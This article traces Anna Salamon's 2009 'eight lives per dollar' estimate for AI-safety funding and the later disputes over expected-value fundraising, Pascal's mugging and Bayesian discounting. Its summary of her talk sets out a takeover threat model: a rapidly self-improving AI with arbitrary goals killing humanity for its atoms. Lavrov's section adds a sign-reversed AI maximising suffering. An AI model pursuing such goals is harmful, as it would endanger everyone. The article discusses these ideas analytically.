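# Anna Salamon's 2009 "eight lives per dollar" estimate and the dispute over expected-value fundraising

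## The 2009 talk and how the number was reached

"Eight lives per dollar" is an estimate of how much good a donation towards safe artificial intelligence might do. Anna Salamon, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), presented it at a conference in New York in October 2009. She multiplied a few guessed probabilities by the world's population and arrived at about 800 lives for every $100. SIAI was a nonprofit concerned with machines far more intelligent than people, and it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Its goal was what it called Friendly AI, a superhuman AI designed to act on human values. Would-be donors wanted to know what a gift to such an organisation was worth, and the charity evaluator GiveWell wrote in *Singularity Summit* (2010) that people had asked it several times.

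The conference was SIAI's annual Singularity Summit, named after the point at which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Ray Kurzweil and David Chalmers to Headline Singularity Summit 2009* (2009), a copy of the press release, gives the dates as 3 and 4 October and the place as the 92nd Street Y. Forbes (2009) reported that more than 800 people attended, that a weekend ticket cost $498, and that the investor Peter Thiel, one of the speakers, had given SIAI more than $100,000. Salamon had only recently joined the research staff, but she gave the opening and closing talks. *Conference sessions* (2009) lists the first at 9:05 on Saturday morning, straight after the welcome, and the second at 4:40 on Sunday afternoon.

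She calculated an expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of saving 100 people, for example, is worth ten lives. Expected values get very large for existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. A few per cent chance of saving everyone alive is worth hundreds of millions of lives.

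Philosophers have long worried about products like this. Pascal's wager argues that an infinite reward justifies belief in God even if God's existence is unlikely, since any probability above zero, multiplied by infinity, is still infinity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Salamon's colleague at SIAI, thought the original wager was easy to answer, because for every god who rewards belief one can imagine another who punishes it, and the infinities cancel. In 2007 he described a finite version, *Pascal's Mugging*, that he found much harder. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our universe to kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows stand for repeated exponentiation, and even the much smaller 3^^^3 is a tower of threes more than seven trillion layers high. Because such a number takes only a few symbols to write, a reasoner who gives simpler hypotheses higher probability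 can't lower the probability of the threat nearly as fast as the mugger can raise the stakes, and so hands over the money. Yudkowsky wasn't willing to pay, but said he had no satisfactory account of why he shouldn't.

### Two talks

In her opening talk, *Shaping the intelligence explosion*, Salamon defended four claims but gave no cost per life and no probabilities. Bryan Bishop typed a rough transcript and posted it that afternoon in Jata's *Singularity Summit* (2009), a mailing-list thread for swapping notes.

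Her first claim was that intelligence can radically transform the world. Almost any goal would be better served by some arrangement other than the present one, and a smarter agent is better at finding that arrangement and bringing it about. Her second claim was that the change may be sudden. The first digital mind will be hard to make, but the next thousand can be made by copying a file, and researchers who can edit a mind directly can try out variations in minutes. If the resulting minds then work on AI themselves, each improvement speeds up the next.

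Salamon's third claim was that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion would kill us. Most arrangements of matter don't have people in them, so an AI with more or less arbitrary goals would have better uses for our atoms. She answered three objections. Some people argue that AIs would keep humans as trading partners, but she said a powerful AI could design better partners. Others argue that AIs would ignore us as we ignore ants, but she pointed out that humans have left less and less alone as they have learned more. Some also expect an AI to absorb human culture and ideas, but she thought it could just as well scrap our culture and redesign it, as programmers do with obsolete code. Her last claim was that a controlled explosion could save us. Nobody can predict what minds in general will do, but a bridge builder only needs to design one bridge that stands up, not predict all possible bridges.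 She put the stakes at 6.7 billion lives, plus all their potential descendants.

Wood (2009), in a summary also titled *Shaping the intelligence explosion*, gives the same four claims and notes that they don't depend on details of the technology. The claims were deliberately general, so the talk gave reasons to think a disaster was possible or likely, but very little basis for putting the probability at 80% rather than 30%. Khan, in *Singularity Summit 2009*, found the end of the talk hurried.

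Salamon gave the number in the Summit's closing talk, "How much it matters to know what matters: A back-of-the-envelope calculation". A back-of-the-envelope estimate multiplies rough guesses to find an order of magnitude, and Salamon spent most of her twenty minutes on why people should make more of them. According to The New Atlantis (2009), a journal whose blog covered the whole Summit, she argued that people act from roles rather than goals. For example, she said, they spend four years in medical school because they like the idea of being a doctor, without having done basic research on what different jobs pay. She recommended writing estimates down and using them to make choices. She thought even an inaccurate estimate was worth writing down, and that one suggesting high stakes was a reason to find out more.

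AI was the worked example in a talk about decision-making, but the number was more than an aside. Salamon had a slide with the figure on it, and according to The New Atlantis, she finished by telling the audience to think "damn hard" about the benefits and risks of the Singularity and to fund AI research and SIAI. Years later, her critics and defenders argued over whether the figure itself was a claim about gifts to SIAI.

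### The arithmetic

The inputs survive in *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong whose author had watched the talk and wanted to redo the sum. There are four of them:

- Somebody eventually builds AI, before humanity dies out in some other way: 80%.
- AI without safeguards kills us: 80%.
- We manage to put safeguards in place: 40%.
- Current work is what saves us: 30%.

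The four probabilities multiply to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.0768, or 7.7%, which Salamon gave as 7%. Multiplying them is valid only if each is the probability given that the earlier conditions hold. The 40%, for instance, has to be the chance of managing safeguards if someone builds AI and it would otherwise be lethal, which may be quite different from the chance of managing them in general.

The 7.7% is the amount by which current work lowers the chance of AI killing everyone. On Salamon's figures, that chance is about 38% (0.8 × 0.6 × 0.8) if safeguards fail 60% of the time and success makes AI safe. Without current work, the same inputs put it at about 46%. The New Atlantis misread the 7.7%, guessing that she meant a 7% chance of the world ending. The LessWrong post correctly treats it as the chance that present efforts would save the world, but credits those efforts to SIAI in particular,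 while the fourth input mentions only "current work".

Seven per cent of 7 billion people is 490 million, and 7.7% is 538 million, so either gives roughly 500 million lives. This leaves out people not yet born, although Salamon had mentioned them the day before. In that respect the estimate was cautious for anyone who thinks future people count.

About twelve and a half minutes into the talk, Salamon told the audience, "You can divide it up, per half day of time, something like 800 lives," and then added, "Per $100 of funding, also something like 800 lives." Supporters and critics later restated the funding figure as eight lives per dollar.

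Neither The New Atlantis nor the LessWrong post gives the total cost she divided by, so the total below is a reconstruction, not her own figure. At eight lives per dollar, saving 490 to 538 million lives would cost $61 million to $67 million. The half-day figure implies 610,000 to 670,000 half days of work, or about 1,200 to 1,350 years at 250 working days a year. Equating half a day with $100 also puts a worker's pay at about $50,000 a year, a plausible salary for a nonprofit researcher in 2009. A total of more than $60 million is hundreds of times the minimum that Forbes reported for Thiel's donations. It looks more like a guess at the cost of the whole job, over many years and perhaps many organisations, than the budget of one small institute.

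If that is right, the answer is an average value, the total benefit divided by the total cost. A donor deciding whether to give needs the marginal value, which is what the next dollar adds, and the two can differ greatly. If the lives saved grow with the square root of spending, because the first researchers take the most promising questions, the last dollar of the $65 million saves four people instead of the average eight. If instead the work is worthless until spending reaches some threshold and complete once it does, only a few dollars make any difference. A neglected field might also have a marginal value above its average, if early money brings in people and funding that would not otherwise have come. Salamon's four inputs can't distinguish between these cases, because none of them describes how the chance of success changes with spending. One commenter under the LessWrong post wanted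 the marginal value, saying that a decision should depend on the difference one's own actions could make.

*Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*, another LessWrong post, attempts to estimate the marginal figure. It imagines that one AI researcher, picked at random, determines the fate of humanity, and asks how much the odds would change if money were spent persuading researchers to take safety seriously. Its inputs are a 10% risk from AI, 30% of researchers who don't take safety seriously but would if someone convinced them, and $100,000 for a year of a graduate student. The result is a reduction in risk of three in a billion per dollar, which the post converts to a little over two expected lives. This conversion is wrong by a factor of ten, since three in a billion times 7 billion people is 21. Its author became "instantly suspicious of the model" on seeing the result, and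 started listing what it had left out. The tenfold error is also a fair reason for suspicion, because it makes so little difference to how the answer feels.

### "The bargain seems robust"

Salamon herself told her listeners not to trust the calculation too much, since it contained many simplifications and estimated figures. She said they should recalculate more carefully if the stakes might be high, applying the lesson of the rest of the talk to her own example.

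Her next remarks are harder to reconcile with that. She said she had discussed the estimate with a lot of people and "the bargain seems robust". She added that under a soft takeoff, in which AI improves gradually rather than in a sudden leap, the figure might be an order of magnitude lower but would still be "unprecedentedly much goodness" for a little money or time. An order of magnitude lower is 0.8 lives per dollar, or $1.25 per life.

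The two remarks can be read as consistent, because one can distrust a number and still trust the ranking it supports if the gap to the next best option is big enough. GiveWell's estimate that year for the health charity VillageReach was less than $1,000 per life, and eight lives per dollar is about 8,000 times better than $1,000 per life. Halving all four of Salamon's probabilities would cut her estimate sixteenfold, to one life for every two dollars, which is still far better than VillageReach. The ranking would flip only if all four were too high by a factor of nearly ten, or one of them by a factor of thousands.

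But the second possibility is the one that matters, and varying the speed of takeoff doesn't test it. The 30% could be too high by a factor of thousands, while the 80% figures could be that far off only if the whole worry about AI is mistaken. Only the 30% concerns whether work under way in 2009 would help, and nobody knew then what kind of AI people would eventually build. An honest range for it might run from a third down to almost zero, or below zero if the work made things worse. The fact that many people agreed adds little support unless they reached their figures independently. Salamon later dropped the word "robust".

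### How people took it

The blogger at The New Atlantis called the case for making estimates a "strangely long wind-up", asked whether Salamon thought she had invented utilitarianism, and found the estimate silly even by the standards of putting a price on life and the talk an underwhelming end to the Summit. This is more ridicule than argument, and it gets the 7% wrong, but it identifies a weakness in the delivery. By the blogger's account, Salamon spends most of her time on why one should calculate and then "breezes through" the calculation, which is the part that needed defending. Popular Science's *Singularity Summit 2009* (2009) joked about the opening talk instead, combining it with the next speaker's idea of copying a volunteer's brain to conclude that humanity's survival might depend on winning over an AI with the tastes of a hard-up college student.

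Others in the audience liked the closing talk. Khan's whole review of it was "Preach it girl!" The Foresight Institute's *Yet More Thoughts on the Singularity Summit* praised it as a very nice presentation of "utility-based meta-decision theory", the theory of how long to spend thinking about what to think about. The reviewer had worked on the same subject in the 1990s and admitted to being partial. The review calls Salamon's conclusion absolutely correct, but takes that conclusion to be that people should put much more effort into AI and other Singularity technologies, including nanotechnology. It also suggests that SIAI's speakers, by dwelling on how badly humans decide things, had made one of the best arguments for developing AI as fast as possible, which is close to the opposite of what SIAI wanted.

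The Foresight Institute's one objection to the calculation itself was that it left out the value of the future AIs' own lives. If we value people above animals because of their intelligence and consciousness, then minds with as much of both deserve the same concern, and more capable minds might deserve more. On this view, counting the AIs' lives would increase the total, but it would also offset part of the 7 billion lives that Salamon's calculation counts as lost if AI replaces humanity.

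The LessWrong post examined the numbers most closely. Its author considered two main ways AI might develop. The author gave a 20% chance that intelligence is "clean", a well-defined quantity that can be reasoned about mathematically, and a 60% chance that it is "messy", dependent on context as fitness is in evolution, so that progress comes slowly and by experiment. The remaining 20% covered everything else. For the clean case, the author found no strong arguments against Salamon's figures and kept them, which gave 7% of 20%, or 1.4%. For the messy case, the author assumed an institute that worked on making messy AI Friendly, and used 70% for AI arriving, 80% for it being lethal, 30% for safeguards and 20% for current work. These multiply to about 3%, and 60% of that is 1.8%.

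The estimate is too rough to distinguish 1.4% from 1.8%, but the two worlds call for different actions. SIAI was working on clean AI, and the author believed that it discouraged work on messy AI. If AI turned out to be messy, nobody would have prepared, and giving money to SIAI "might have a small negative expected life cost". The best use of the next hour or dollar was therefore to find out which world we live in. Salamon had recommended using estimates in just this way, although the conclusion is very different from her claim of eight lives saved per dollar.

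Commenters questioned whether "different" meant "harmful". One argued that research on the wrong kind of AI would simply not work, and that researchers borrow ideas from both camps anyway. Another thought SIAI was right to concentrate on clean AI because most academics worked on the messy kind, which made additional clean research more valuable. The author replied that very few of those academics were trying to make messy AI safe.

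The angriest response came from a reader who voted the post down for making numbers up and called a statement like "Probability that AI will kill us = 80%" "entirely devoid of content". A defender replied that the 80% was Salamon's, as the post said, and that whether she had invented it was a separate issue. That issue is the more important one, and the defender left it open. The discussion then moved to whether a long chain of reasoning is better than a crude comparison with similar past cases. A critic preferred the crude comparison because a long chain gives you more places to fool yourself. The post's author was happy to make all the figures "a lot smaller across the board", since the point was the conflict between the two worlds.

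Another commenter had built a calculator that let anyone enter their own numbers, with defaults that were supposed to be Salamon's. It favoured more spending on AI research. It also gave huge returns for almost any other kind of existential-risk research, because counting 7 billion lives makes any such estimate very large. The commenter's remaining reason for preferring AI was that a successful AI would solve the other risks as well.

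## The 2011 fundraiser and the case for discounting rough estimates

By the summer of 2011, people were using the estimate to argue about donations. Several major donors had agreed to match every gift to SIAI until the end of August, up to a total of $125,000, and in July LessWrong readers discussed the appeal in a comment thread. Peter Hurford (now Peter Wildeford) was sceptical. A donor who posted as Rain replied by citing Salamon's talk and gave the return as eight lives per dollar. At that rate, the $250,000 from a fully matched drive would save two million people.

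Rain described Salamon's average over all current work as the return on the next gift to one institute. A donor wants to know that return, but Salamon had not calculated it.

Jacob Steinhardt, who later became a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, thought a figure like eight lives per dollar was probably wrong. He argued that a sensible prior (what one believes about a quantity before seeing a particular estimate of it) gives such a figure very little probability, so it takes a lot of evidence to make it credible. He also thought it was a bad general policy to believe sketchy arguments for extreme conclusions, and wanted to know why this one should be an exception. Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong regular, replied that estimates are the best we have. He argued that a disaster can happen even if the warning about it wasn't rigorous, and that someone who avoids every uncertain action with huge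 stakes is sure to be no help.

Steinhardt said that if there were many such actions, he would be among the first to take them, since some would succeed. But he guessed that even unlimited funding for research would cut existential risk by only about 1%, and that people judge small probabilities so badly that even 1% might be far too high. Paul Christiano, later a well-known AI safety researcher, didn't share this prior. He could imagine many worlds in which small efforts have disproportionate effects, and he doubted that Steinhardt was 97% confident that people have so little control over the future. Christiano added that this was not a reason to support SIAI in particular.

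Their estimates differed less than their conclusions did. If Steinhardt meant one percentage point, that is 70 million lives. Even at a total cost of $7 billion, each life would cost $100, a tenth of GiveWell's upper figure for VillageReach. His estimate favoured the research, but he still declined to act on it because he didn't trust estimates of that kind.

Steven Kaas, who posted as steven0461, restated the estimate as a probability of averting extinction. Eight lives out of 7 billion is about one in a billion, so each dollar would have to buy a one-in-a-billion chance of averting extinction. Doubling SIAI's budget for a year would then buy about a 1 in 2,000 chance, which implies a budget of around $500,000. The calculation ignores the matching and any diminishing returns. Kaas didn't find 1 in 2,000 obviously crazy, but it was more than he would credit to an organisation just because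 it claimed to be reducing extinction risk.

Michael Vassar, SIAI's president, said the figure was in line with his own estimates, and that no credible procedure could give an answer at least ten times lower. This is a stronger claim than Salamon's, and he had an obvious interest in the answer. People have little feel for the difference between 1 in 2,000, which does sound modest, and 1 in 200 million. At the lower probability, SIAI would need $12,500 to save a life, and VillageReach would be a much better choice.

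### The minicamp estimate

That year's other estimate, *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*, came out of an evening's brainstorming at a workshop called the Rationality Minicamp. The plan was to pay for 100 good papers on AI safety in the right journals, which would win over the 30% of researchers who were open to persuasion. The papers would cost $10 million in all, and success would remove three percentage points of the assumed 10% risk:

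0.1 × 0.3 / (100 × $100,000) = 3 × 10⁻⁹ per dollar

Correcting the post's tenfold error gives 21 lives per dollar. The author thought that only a further penalty of a factor of about 1,000 could stop AI safety from being an extraordinarily good deal. The author couldn't find such a penalty and resolved to give money to SIAI if they ever became very rich. Reducing the corrected estimate to $1,000 per life would take a penalty of a factor of 21,000.

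Commenters soon found reasons to lower the estimate. Yudkowsky objected that a researcher who cares about safety doesn't thereby know how to build a safe AI. Persuasion can usually only make that researcher stop, he argued, and then the next one in line destroys the world a little later. If winning people over were enough, he wrote, he would put almost all his effort into publicity and academia. Guy Srinivasan divided the figure of 21 lives per dollar by 10 because a careless rival might have the same insight before the careful researcher could use it, and by another 30 because most of the people won over wouldn't be careful in the right way. The result is 0.07 lives per dollar, or about $14 per life.

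Another reader asked where the 10% came from, and why it shouldn't be 0.000001%. Neither the post nor the reader gave an argument for their figure, but switching from 10% to 0.000001% raises the estimated cost of saving a life from five cents to nearly $500,000, a far larger change than Srinivasan's careful reductions make.

In one comment, SIAI staff explained that a couple of participants had drafted the model, that SIAI didn't advocate it, and that persuading 30% of researchers that the risk matters would make the world safer by much less than 30%. In a separate comment, a staff member argued that commercial and military competition favours reckless projects, so assuming a random draw among researchers overstates safety. The same commenter thought these assumptions would also exaggerate the chances of SIAI's own plan, in which a small team would build Friendly AI itself. SIAI had planned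 a paper on AI-risk philanthropy in 2010, but the outside author never delivered it and a replacement still hadn't finished.

### Karnofsky's adjustment

In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (August 2011), co-founder Holden Karnofsky developed a complaint much like Steinhardt's, though he didn't discuss Salamon's figure. He objected to ranking options by their raw expected-value estimates, with no preference for well-grounded estimates over shaky ones. One of his targets was the claim that charities fighting human extinction must be the best ones because "any imaginable probability of success" gives them a higher expected value than the rest. He didn't object to maximising expected value, and said afterwards that he wasn't arguing against existential-risk charities as such.

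Suppose you can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but your wild guess is that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives. If you act on the raw estimates, you let the child drown. A more everyday case is choosing between a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars and one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the 200 reviews. The website BeerAdvocate addressed this problem by treating every beer as if it had ten extra reviews at the site's average score, then 3.66. Under the same rule, the restaurant with three reviews scores 3.97 and the one with 200 scores 4.70.

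Charities don't have review counts, so Karnofsky asked Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, to write up a version based on the error in the estimate. This Bayesian adjustment moves an estimate towards the prior, and moves it further the less reliable the estimate is. In this version, both the prior and the error follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). The adjusted value is an average of the prior's mean and the estimate, each weighted by one over its variance (the square of the standard deviation, which measures spread).

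Karnofsky set the prior's mean at 0 and its standard deviation at 1, so the units are standard deviations of how much good one's actions usually do. For an estimate X with an error of s, the adjusted value is X/(s² + 1). A fairly reliable estimate of 10, with an error of 1, becomes 10/2 = 5. But a back-of-the-envelope estimate might easily be worth nothing, so he gave it an error as large as the estimate itself, and the formula becomes:

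adjusted value = X/(X² + 1)

An estimate of 10 is now worth 10/101, or about 0.1, and an estimate of 1,000 is worth about 0.001. Past a certain point, a higher rough estimate should move you less. This deals with Pascal's mugger, since a threat to harm 3^^^3 people counts for less than a threat to harm one.

Karnofsky's formula also differs sharply from the usual way to be cautious, which is to assume that the estimate is 99.99% likely to be worthless and multiply it by the remaining 0.01%. That method would reduce an estimate of 1,000,000 to 100, while Karnofsky's formula reduces it to 0.000001.

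Karnofsky extended the model that November in GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*. For a single estimate of X with a standard error of X, the adjusted value peaks at 0.5 when X = 1 and falls as X grows. Several independent estimates that agree deserve more weight, because averaging K of them divides the variance of the error by K. A hundred independent estimates of 10, each with a standard error of 10, have a combined standard error of 1 and an adjusted value of 5. Karnofsky warned that formal estimates of the same thing are rarely independent, since they tend to share data and assumptions. Salamon's estimate and the minicamp's both multiply 7 billion lives by guesses from people in the same small community, so their rough agreement adds little. He thought it better to examine a charity from many different angles, as an investigative journalist would, and check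 whether its claims hold up.

The mathematics was only an illustration for him. He trusted his intuitions more than the framework, and didn't think he could usefully say what the right prior for charities was. Amodei, in a comment under the August post, was also less concerned with the formula than with the habit of calculating. He wrote that expected value might be the right goal but a poor working method, much as nobody would explain the Second World War by simulating elementary particles. He thought the language of expected value had a "dangerously seductive quality", because people seem to forget the caveats once the numbers are written down. He also doubted that he would ever face a real choice between an existential-risk charity and a poverty charity, since most of the threats people had proposed were too distant or too poorly understood to act on.

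A commenter called Jonah S. replied that the true values of charities may differ by many orders of magnitude, and that people often can't grasp differences that large by intuition. People don't need a formula to prefer a restaurant with 200 reviews, but they can't judge by gut feeling whether one charity is ten times or ten thousand times better than another. This seems right, and it's the best reason for doing calculations like Salamon's.

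### Thin tails

Yudkowsky objected that Karnofsky's prior and evidence couldn't both be correct, because each gave almost no probability to the values that were plausible under the other. He thought that anyone who saw this should admit to being confused instead of multiplying the two curves together. He was right about the reliable estimate. If the prior and the error each have a standard deviation of 1, an estimate of 10 or more should turn up less than once in a trillion tries, so the most likely explanation is a mistake in the assumptions. But the objection doesn't apply to the rough estimates that mattered for the argument, because an estimate of 10 is unremarkable when the error has a standard deviation of 10.

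Two readers questioned the size of that error. Ron Noble pointed out that if the error grows with the estimate, then the better you think a charity is, the higher the probability you must assign to it being the worst ever. Toby Ord, a philosopher and the founder of Giving What We Can, doubted that the error should grow so fast and suggested X/2 or the square root of X. With X/2 the adjusted value still falls for large estimates, but with the square root it becomes X/(X + 1), which keeps rising towards 1. Karnofsky replied that a rough estimate has about the same chance of being worthless however high it is, and that if higher estimates always counted for more, the mugger's argument would succeed. He also found the falling curve natural, because if he had calculated that bed nets save a life for $0.0001, he would have assumed he had made a mistake.

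The more serious problem was that the prior was a normal distribution, which gives extreme values almost no probability. Carl Shulman, another commenter, noted that it puts the chance of a charity being more than four standard deviations above the median at one in tens of thousands, and more than seven at one in hundreds of billions. Yet vaccination in poor countries appears to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical lifesaving spending in rich ones. Someone who held this prior couldn't believe, even in hindsight, that smallpox vaccination did far more good than the average charity.

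Shulman then argued that if humanity has a long future ahead, some ways of averting extinction must be immensely cost-effective, including asteroid tracking, which people have already paid for. The claim that no charity can be immensely cost-effective would therefore imply that humanity is doomed or has a limited future, and he argued that nobody should be able to learn that from their opinions about charities.

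Karnofsky agreed that a literal normal prior was unreasonable but defended a log-normal one, in which the order of magnitude follows the bell curve. Shulman thought this was better but still too confident. A log-normal prior can give very different answers depending on where it is centred. If charities centre on $1,000 per life with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, and Salamon's estimate has an error of two orders, her estimate gets a fifth of the weight. Eight lives per dollar is 3.9 orders of magnitude better than $1,000 per life, so the adjusted midpoint is 0.78 orders of magnitude better, or six times. The average is about 50 times better, or $20 per life, because a few very high values pull it up. If charities centre on $100,000 per life instead, the average is about $800 per life, roughly level with VillageReach.

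The adjustment greatly reduces her estimate in both cases, but whether it reduces it enough depends on what a typical charity achieves and which charities count as typical. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) later linked Karnofsky's essay to the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the highest of several noisy estimates to be too high, and questioned whether a Bayesian adjustment does much to solve the problem.

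### Kaas's defence of existential-risk charity

MIRI paid for the longest reply, Kaas's *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (2013), which came two years after the fundraiser. The paper starts by restating Karnofsky's point without bell curves. In its example, an invention called a metawidget is worth 0 with probability 0.4999, 1 with probability 0.5, and 100 with probability 0.0001. An analysis that is right half the time, and otherwise picks one of the three values at random, gives an answer of 100. That answer is four times as likely if the true value is 100 as if it isn't, but a value of 100 was so improbable beforehand that it still contributes only 0.04 to the expected value, compared with 0.5 from a value of 1.

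The argument depends on whether the probability of having at least a given impact falls faster than the impact rises, as Karnofsky had noted in his replies. If the best outcome in the example were worth 10,000 instead, with the same prior probability, it would contribute 4 and far outweigh everything else.

Kaas's smaller complaint was that the adjustment can count the same doubts twice. It treats an estimate as a raw measurement, but people have often allowed for their own doubts before giving an estimate, and a reader should then adjust only for differences between their own priors and the estimator's. GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* gives a similar reason for being sceptical about each input instead of marking down the final answer. Salamon's 30% was an opinion of this sort, not a measurement, but this is only a limited defence of it, because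 someone like Steinhardt disagreed with the opinion itself.

To find out how sceptical a donor would have to be to prefer international aid, Kaas assumed that a charity either achieves its estimated value or achieves nothing. He compared Salamon's estimate of eight lives per dollar, rounded to ten cents per life, with $1,000 per life for aid. Aid is the better choice only if the chance that her estimate is correct is below about 1 in 10,000. This counts only people alive today, and a donor who also cares about future generations would need to be far more sceptical.

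One in 10,000 is a very low probability for a carefully argued claim, but the test is more favorable to Salamon than it looks, because it ignores the possibility that the work does harm and treats her average as the value of the next dollar. Kaas also considered asteroids, for which the numbers are much more certain. An impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs happens about once every hundred million years, and a search costing roughly $100 million ruled one out for the near future. That works out at about $10,000 per present life, which is worse than aid unless future people count, and 100,000 times worse than the figure for AI. Kaas suggested that donors might have neglected such a good opportunity in AI because experts disagreed about whether AI was a risk at all, the subject spans many fields, and the idea sounds absurd. He admitted that these are also reasons to think the problem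 may not exist.

His main example of a less extreme prior is a power law, under which large impacts are rare but much less so than under a bell curve. The example assumes that every charity saves at least 10 lives per $1 million, and that the chance of saving at least X lives is inversely proportional to X^1.5. One charity in 1,000 then saves at least 1,000 lives, the figure he used for aid, and one in a million saves at least 100,000, the figure he used for existential risk. He thought good reasoning could make up for this thousandfold difference in prior odds, because most of the million charities can obviously be ruled out and because people overcome worse odds whenever they recognise a friend in a foreign city.

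But Kaas's figure of 100,000 lives per $1 million works out to $10 per life, and Salamon's is 80 times better. On the same power law, eight lives per dollar is a one-in-700-million claim. To match aid, it would need evidence about 90 times as strong as that which picks out the best aid charity in a thousand. It's hard to see how multiplying four guesses could provide evidence that strong, though recognising a friend's face easily does.

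If the tail is thicker, so that probability falls more slowly than impact rises, no such evidence is needed, but then Pascal's mugging is a problem again. Kaas listed possible solutions, such as limiting how much any outcome can matter, but didn't think one could choose a prior just because it leads to sensible decisions. He proposed imagining a magic coin that always lands heads if humanity has a vast future that we can protect, and is otherwise fair. Most people would change their minds after a few dozen heads in a row, so their prior can't be as extreme as Karnofsky's model requires.

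This is a good argument against using a prior to dismiss all existential-risk charities, and Kaas claimed little more than that. He accepted that organisations probably overestimate their own effectiveness. He also accepted that donors would have to investigate each charity separately and check whether more money for MIRI might do harm, as Karnofsky had by then argued it would.

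## Mockery, the charge of Pascal's mugging, and Salamon's revision, 2012 to 2014

Dmytry Lavrov's satirical essay *All heil the Robot Jesus*, which he put on his own website around 2012, also centers on the possibility of doing harm. He had read the fundraiser thread in which Rain, Nesov and Vassar defended eight lives per dollar, and he compared SIAI's supporters to Christian evangelists. He joked that at that price a donor could avert a war crime for $10,000. Lavrov thought the figure was easy to dismiss as a Pascal's wager or a scam, but that it needed a proper answer because some people were falling for it.

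Lavrov answers that the figure isn't an expected value. An expected value adds up every possible outcome, good and bad, while Salamon's sum contains only the outcome in which current work saves everybody. If someone adds up only a few outcomes, the total mostly reflects which ones they picked. Estimating the full sum would take a large, representative sample of outcomes, and he doesn't think anyone has a way to draw one.

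To show how easy it is to reach eight lives, he introduces an evil pet butterfly. Each flap of its wings has a 1% chance of eventually causing hurricanes that kill 800 people, so he saves 0.01 × 800 = 8 lives whenever he discourages it from flapping. But he left out the chance that keeping the butterfly still could also cause a hurricane. Nobody can tell which is more likely, so the expected value of discouraging it is about zero.

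Lavrov suggests some outcomes that SIAI might have left out. Its staff might annoy the editors of important journals and make it harder for other people to publish safety research. Or researchers might write human well-being into an AI's goals, but a typo or a subtle bug could reverse the sign and make the AI maximise suffering. Suffering people might need fewer resources than happy ones, so there could be billions of times more of them. If the bad outcome is a billion times as bad as the good one is good, the chance of a reversal has to be below about one in a billion for the expected good to outweigh the expected harm. Lavrov invented this scenario to show that anyone can change the result of such a calculation, and he recommends ignoring both his estimate and SIAI's.

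The butterfly comparison is unfair to Salamon in one respect. We have no idea which way a flap will change the weather, but people who are trying to make AI safe have some reason to expect that they'll make it safer. To cancel her estimate, the same work would have to add 7.7 percentage points to the risk in other ways, for example by drawing more people into building AI. That's possible, but it needs an argument. Lavrov is right that her calculation leaves out any such added risk, and that an organisation raising money has little incentive to look for it.

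A LessWrong commenter called private_messaging made a similar point in 2013, under Kaas's reply to Karnofsky. The commenter argued that people cause the risk from AI, so funding some groups can increase it, and that you can't learn whether an organisation's total effect is positive from its own list of benefits. Another commenter objected that such a list is still evidence, and occasionally evidence that the total is negative. Kaas agreed that his defence had assumed mostly helpful charities, and passed on Shulman's suggestion to treat whether a charity helps or harms as one uncertain quantity and the scale of its effects as another, then multiply them. If the scale is eight lives per dollar, with a 55% chance that the work saves that many lives and a 45% chance that it causes that many deaths, the expected value is 0.8 lives saved per dollar. If the two chances are equal, the expected value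 is zero at any scale.

### Is a 7% chance a mugging?

Karnofsky started the argument about Pascal's mugging in the comments under *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*. He agreed with Kaas that a vast possible payoff neither rules out a charity nor shows that it's a good one. He added that people who rely on such payoffs tend to neglect the indirect effects of ordinary good deeds, since helping one person can lead to others being helped and might, with a small probability, have an enormous impact too. But he thought many readers considered a mugging-type argument enough to establish that a charity was outstanding.

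Yudkowsky asked, "Who?" He said he had coined the term "Pascal's mugging" for something he thought was a fallacy, and he was pretty sure that a large majority of LessWrong wouldn't pay the mugger. private_messaging replied with a link to the 2011 fundraiser thread.

The commenter ArisKatsaris said that this proved nothing, because one could just as easily call someone who buys health insurance a victim of Pascal's mugging, and suggested that a better test would be to offer people 3^^^3 units of happiness for the contents of their bank account and see who accepts. David Gerard, another commenter, wondered whether only numbers like 3^^^3 counted, and said that any reasonable person who heard "8 lives saved per dollar donated" would class it with Pascal's mugging. ArisKatsaris replied that the mugging is an unsolved problem in decision theory, not a catchphrase for attacking calculations one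 finds unintuitive. If a stranger offers to turn your dollar into three by magic, you can refuse because the chance that he can do it is below one in three. It's much harder to say precisely why you should also refuse when he offers to save 3^^^3 lives.

Shulman thought that putting an upper limit on how much any outcome can be worth was a perfectly good mathematical answer. He also pointed out that the mugger claims both that enormous payoffs are possible and that paying him is likelier to produce one than any other use of the money. Ordinary evidence can do little to refute the first claim but easily refutes the second. Similarly, a donor who accepts that the stakes are enormous should still compare SIAI with other ways of reducing the same risk.

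Yudkowsky himself answered that low probabilities, not large payoffs, define Pascal's wager. He said he had explained this several times and been ignored, so he typed it in capitals three times in a row. One earlier explanation was *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy*, published in March 2009, seven months before Salamon's talk. There he argued that people dismiss gambles with big payoffs as Pascal's wagers, even though a big payoff doesn't make the probability small or guarantee an opposite possibility that cancels it out. He accepted that a person might wake up in a dystopia and not be allowed to die, but thought such possibilities were too exotic to balance the good ones. Lavrov's reversed AI is harder to dismiss this way, because it's supposed to be so much worse than success is good that it could outweigh success even if it were less likely.

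Gerard conceded that the label wasn't his real objection. He thought it was silly to multiply a tiny probability by a huge payoff and expect others to act on the result. private_messaging conceded nothing and pointed out that Pascal had started with a probability of one half. Yudkowsky replied that Pascal himself saw that the argument didn't depend on that figure, and that this is why people regard the wager as a fallacy instead of a bad guess.

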